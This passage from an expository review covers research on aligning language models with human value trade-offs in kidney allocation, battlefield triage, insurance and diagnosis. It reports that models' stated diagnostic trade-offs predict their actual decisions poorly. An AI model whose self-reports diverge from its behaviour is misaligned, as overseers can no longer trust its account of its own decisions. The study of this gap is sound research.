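A second experiment combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem and skin cancer in remission) into eight profiles. The 289 participants compared every profile with every other. They generally put age ahead of drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. A simple points system can produce this pattern. If youth is worth 3 points, light drinking 2 and good health 2, a young heavy drinker beats an old light drinker in the same health, 3 points to 2. A young heavy drinker who has had cancer loses to a healthy old light drinker,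 3 points to 4.

The two DeepSeek models almost always chose the younger patient, whatever else the profiles contained, and Llama 3.3 almost always chose the lighter drinker. A points system can express such a strict priority only if one attribute outweighs all the others combined. The models therefore matched people on which facts count in a patient's favour but combined those facts differently.

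In the third experiment, when one patient was better in every respect, over 90% of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. When different considerations favored different patients, most models often chose the patient that only a minority of people chose. These models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list.

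### Training on 3,960 decisions

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on decisions by 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs. The models were trained on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in total, and tested on the last 10. As with Centaur, the researchers trained only low-rank adapters. People had to pick a patient in one version of the data, but could also flip a coin in the other. The table shows how often each model predicted a person's decision.

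| Model | No coin, before training | No coin, after training | Coin allowed, before training | Coin allowed, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |
| Small neural network | – | 77% | – | 67% |

Training on a few thousand human choices made the models' predictions much more accurate. Before training, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, and afterwards they did so about as often. Their preferences about dependents also moved towards people's. However, the decision tree did as well as the best language model while using at most four yes-or-no questions about each pair of patients. A hospital committee could read such a tree and dispute its rules, which is hard to do with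 an adapter.

None of the models flipped the coin before training. After training they flipped it often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a decision. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models failed to learn people's more nuanced preferences.

The trained models may have predicted people's coin flips only slightly better than chance. Before training, the models never flipped, and their accuracy was a fifth to a quarter lower with the coin than without it, which suggests that people flipped in roughly that share of cases. A model that flipped equally often but at random would make 75% to 80% of its flips in cases where people didn't flip, and would miss the same share of people's flips. But the test may have been impossible to pass, because the prompt described the patients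 and not the person deciding. If some people flip often and others never do, nobody could tell from the patients alone when someone would flip.

The researchers also fitted a separate small neural network to 20 of each person's decisions and tested it on that person's other 20. When flipping a coin was allowed, these networks were right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the network trained on everyone's decisions together. The two tests divided the data differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that indecision depends heavily on the person.

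Language models made little use of the same 20 decisions when given them in a prompt. Without the coin, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57% when the decisions were added, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, learned about people's attitudes to risk from 13 choices. Nobody seems to have repeated the kidney test with models that recent.

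### Is flipping a coin an error?

If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the values of saving each patient, a fair coin gives an expected value of

$$\tfrac12U_A+\tfrac12U_B\le\max(U_A,U_B)$$

By this standard, flipping is harmless when the two values are equal and a mistake otherwise. But the formula assigns value only to who gets the kidney. Someone who thinks both patients deserve a chance also values how the decision is made, and for that person the flip can be better than either choice. People may also flip because they don't want to decide who dies or because they are tired of the questions, and the recorded choice would be the same for all of these reasons.

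Follow-up questions could separate some of the reasons people flip a coin. Suppose someone flips a coin to choose between two similar patients, and the experimenter then gives one patient a slightly longer life expectancy. A person who saw a near tie should now choose that patient, while a person who believes in equal chances should keep flipping. Someone who just wants to finish would probably flip even if one patient were better in every respect. Dickerson and colleagues ran a related test on language models, replacing the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", but the models still rarely chose them.

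Refusing to choose differs from flipping a coin because it leaves the kidney unallocated. An assistant that advises a transplant team may be right to refuse in a contested case, since the team can discuss it. However, the team gains nothing from an assistant that refuses as often as the public does but in the wrong cases. So indecision can be worth copying as a value only if the training data give some indication of why people were undecided.

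### Matching a particular decision-maker

Some researchers try to match one decision-maker instead of copying a population. Much of this work comes from In the Moment, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Turek (2024) describes its goal as algorithms for battlefield triage that share the key attributes of trusted humans.

A decision-maker attribute is a tendency that affects how someone chooses when experts disagree about the answer. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) used six: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing to treat current patients, moral desert (favouring patients who have behaved well) and utilitarianism. They wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the possible answers as high or low in an attribute. If the target is high risk aversion, a model scores 1 for choosing an answer labelled that way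 and 0 otherwise. Its alignment accuracy is its average score.

The researchers described the target attribute in the prompt and used a vote to make the answers more stable. The model answered five times with the target description and five times with the opposite one. Each answer given with the target description added a vote to the option it chose, and each answer given with the opposite description subtracted one. If four of the five target answers and one of the five opposite answers chose patient A, A got three votes. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters matched about 50% of targets with no description, 78% with one and 85% with the vote. Falcon, a smaller model, hardly improved.

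These models are old, and the task was fairly easy because the researchers designed the labels to be obvious. The task tested whether a model can follow a definition, not whether it can choose as a real medic would.

Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, applied the same method to insurance. They invented three buyers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1, who each had to choose among four plans with different costs. They gave descriptions of the buyers to GPT-5 and GPT-4, and compared these models with an older type of system, often called rule-based, that worked mainly from past cases. This system learned from 5,000 example questions, found the past decisions most similar to each plan, estimated the risk tolerance each plan implied, and picked the plan whose estimate was closest to the buyer's risk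 tolerance.

On 1,000 test questions per buyer, the case-based system was right 89.2% of the time, GPT-5 89.5% and GPT-4 89.2%. The largest gap was about nine decisions in 3,000. The language models were almost perfect for the two extreme buyers but noticeably worse for the moderate one, for whom the case-based system was more accurate.

Mainali and colleagues think moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes. The vote may have added to the problem, because for the moderate buyer it subtracted votes from whatever the cautious and bold buyers would choose. The correct plan therefore lost votes when it was also the right one for the cautious buyer. The answers for the moderate buyer are also less certain than they look, because the researchers used a neural network to estimate the risk tolerance behind each plan from data with only four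 levels.

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) found that models given prompts describing low levels of moral and other attributes still tended towards high levels, probably because of their training. Methods that used regression to estimate numerical scores were less affected.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, measured the attributes of 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and showed them decisions by AI systems that matched those attributes to different degrees. Participants trusted a system more when it matched them more closely, but the correlation was only about 0.22. In a forced choice, they picked a matched system over a standard one 85% of the time. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a similar trial that British and American scientists ran in October 2025, but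 gives no results. Participants in that trial learned only afterwards that the other "medic" was an AI.

A medic's trust in a system is a poor measure of whether the patients did well. One attribute in McVay and colleagues' study was how far a medic favours patients from their own unit, and a system that matches a medic on this will favour those patients too. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. The standard model treats the thief first, while a model set to high moral desert treats the other patient first, citing "moral merit". A medic who holds that view may welcome the decision, although the thief never agreed to have care allocated that way.

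### Recovering the costs behind a diagnosis

The trade-off in diagnosis is easier to measure. A missed illness and a false alarm both do harm, and deferring the decision for more tests takes time and money. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much weight a model's decisions give to each of these three drawbacks.

They asked a model for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, for a decision. Let *p* be that probability. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed diagnosis costs *f* and deferral costs *d*, the expected costs of the three decisions are

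$$\text{diagnose: }1-p\qquad\text{rule out: }f\,p\qquad\text{defer: }d$$

Suppose a model rules out an illness when it puts the probability below 5%, diagnoses it above 70% and defers in between. Let the loss be 1 for a false alarm, *f* for a missed diagnosis and *d* for deferring. At 70%, diagnosing and deferring must have the same expected loss, so *d* is 1 − 0.70, or 0.30. At 5%, ruling out and deferring must have the same expected loss, so 0.05*f* is 0.30 and *f* is 6. The model acts as if a missed diagnosis were six times as bad as a false alarm. For a patient with a 20% chance of illness, the expected loss is 0.80 for diagnosing, 1.20 for ruling out and 0.30 for deferring, so the model should defer.

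Because real decisions don't switch so neatly, Yamin and colleagues used the softmax choice rule, with lower costs in place of higher values, and searched for the costs that made the model's actual decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the costs matter, because multiplying all three by the same number greater than 1 just makes the predicted choices less random. With costs of 5, 30 and 1.5, which have the same ratios as in the example, the rule predicts that the model will defer for this patient 91% of the time.

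### Whether models know their own trade-offs

The researchers tested four model settings on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. They also asked each model directly for the relative costs. The table shows how often the model's actual decision was the best one according to each set of costs. For the last column, they included the model's own probability estimate in the prompt that asked for a decision, then inferred the costs from those decisions.

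| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs recovered from its decisions | Recovered costs, probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The weights that models said they gave to diagnostic errors predicted their decisions poorly, and models often exaggerated how much worse a missed diagnosis was than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient did not reliably help. Weights recovered from the decisions predicted them better, partly because they were fitted to the same decisions used as the test.

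The researchers also asked a slightly different question from the one they wanted answered. They asked what the relative costs "should be", which invites an opinion about good medicine rather than a description of the model's own habits. A doctor might give an equally inaccurate answer without lacking self-knowledge. Either way, a hospital can't rely on a model's stated trade-offs to predict what the model will do.

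Including a probability in the prompt changed the trade-offs themselves. Some models deferred almost every case when given only the patient's details, which implies that they attached almost no penalty to deferral. With a probability in the prompt, they deferred less, as if that penalty had increased. A model may therefore not have a single set of trade-offs that holds across prompts.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The recovered ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many stopped short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high thinking and 25% with minimal thinking, and most often for DeepSeek-R1. The benefit a model actually gained correlated at 0.56 with the benefit expected if it had adopted the given costs exactly. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers calculated the expected benefit from the costs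 the model had actually adopted. So the recovered costs reflect how the models make decisions, even though instructions control those costs only loosely.

### Checking a model trained on human choices

Yamin and colleagues tested general models, but their method would also suit a model trained on doctors' decisions. Suppose some doctors order extra tests mainly because they fear lawsuits. A model that copied them would predict their decisions very well, but no one could learn the doctors' motive or the burden on patients from its accuracy. The recovered ratios might show that the model assigns almost no penalty to deferral. A developer could estimate these ratios before and after training, compare both sets with the doctors' own, and ask clinicians and patients whether they accept the result. People can debate whether a missed diagnosis is six times as bad as a false alarm much more easily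 than they can inspect millions of parameters.

This requires trusting the stated probabilities. If the model in the made-up case gives a probability of 5% but acts as if the risk were 10%, the true value of *f* is 3, not 6. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in the probabilities barely changed the ratios, but a consistent gap between a model's stated probabilities and those its decisions imply would change them. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that false beliefs and unusual wants can lead to the same decision. Asking for the probability helps only to the extent that the answer is sincere and accurate. The same applies to the doctors, who would also have to state a probability for each patient.

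The method could also be tried on the kidney decisions, with weights for age, drinking and dependents replacing the three costs. These decisions don't require guessing a probability, so the main difficulty would be models that follow a strict priority, which no set of moderate weights can describe.

### When a majority becomes a rule

Suppose 70% of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients. If a randomly chosen citizen decided each case, the older patient would get the kidney 30% of the time. A model that always returns the most common answer would never recommend the older patient. Each recommendation would have majority support, but the overall allocation would be more extreme than the public's choices.

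In the kidney experiments, both people and models treated a serious crime as a reason not to choose a patient, but people were willing to let other facts, such as dependent children, outweigh a criminal record, and models often did not. Dickerson and colleagues also cite earlier research on moral and legal judgement in which language models' answers varied less than people's and exaggerated the majority's tendencies. Such exaggeration can amplify a reasonable view as well as a bias. Many people would defend giving some priority to the young, but it is harder to see why a past conviction should affect who gets a transplant at all.

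Scoring models by accuracy can make this worse, because it rewards them for giving the majority's answer every time. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the full spread of human choices, and recommend that systems display several defensible options with their frequencies instead of one verdict. A doctor could then see, for example, that a third of people disagree. Drawing the decision at random from those frequencies would be a bad idea, because some cases would then be decided by prejudice.

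### Whose choices should count

Most participants in the kidney experiments, like those in Psych-101, came from Western, educated and fairly rich populations. But even a perfectly representative sample of the public may be the wrong group to ask, and the right group seems to depend on the decision.

Patients have the strongest claim to have their own preferences used when they bear most of the consequences. Someone who dreads surgery may reasonably accept a higher risk of a missed diagnosis than another patient would, and a diagnostic assistant could use that person's preferences instead of an average. This doesn't work for allocating a donor kidney, because each patient would presumably choose themselves.

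Clinicians know more about what will happen to a patient, which is a good reason to use their probability estimates but a weaker reason to use their values. Their values also differ. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, some physicians based triage on official guidelines and frailty scores, while others emphasised available resources or their own experience. A model trained on clinicians' choices would average over these differences or follow the practice of whichever hospital supplied the most data.

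The public has a good claim to decide how to share out scarce organs, since it supplies them and anyone might need one. However, a survey gives a prejudice the same weight as a considered judgement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) points out that building a model that can adopt different values requires deciding which values are acceptable, and that this choice may be arbitrary. Choice data can't settle that question, because knowing how many people gave drinkers lower priority doesn't tell us whether they were justified in doing so.

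Using a model may also hide that people made this decision. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants described autonomous programs as free of bias more often than they described human decision-makers that way. Just as a patient turned down by a committee can ask who was on it, a patient turned down by a model trained on the choices of 132 strangers should be able to find out who they were and which facts they were allowed to consider. If a hospital decides that criminal records shouldn't count, it can leave them out of the descriptions given to the model, but it would also have to check for other details that might reveal them, such as a gap in employment.
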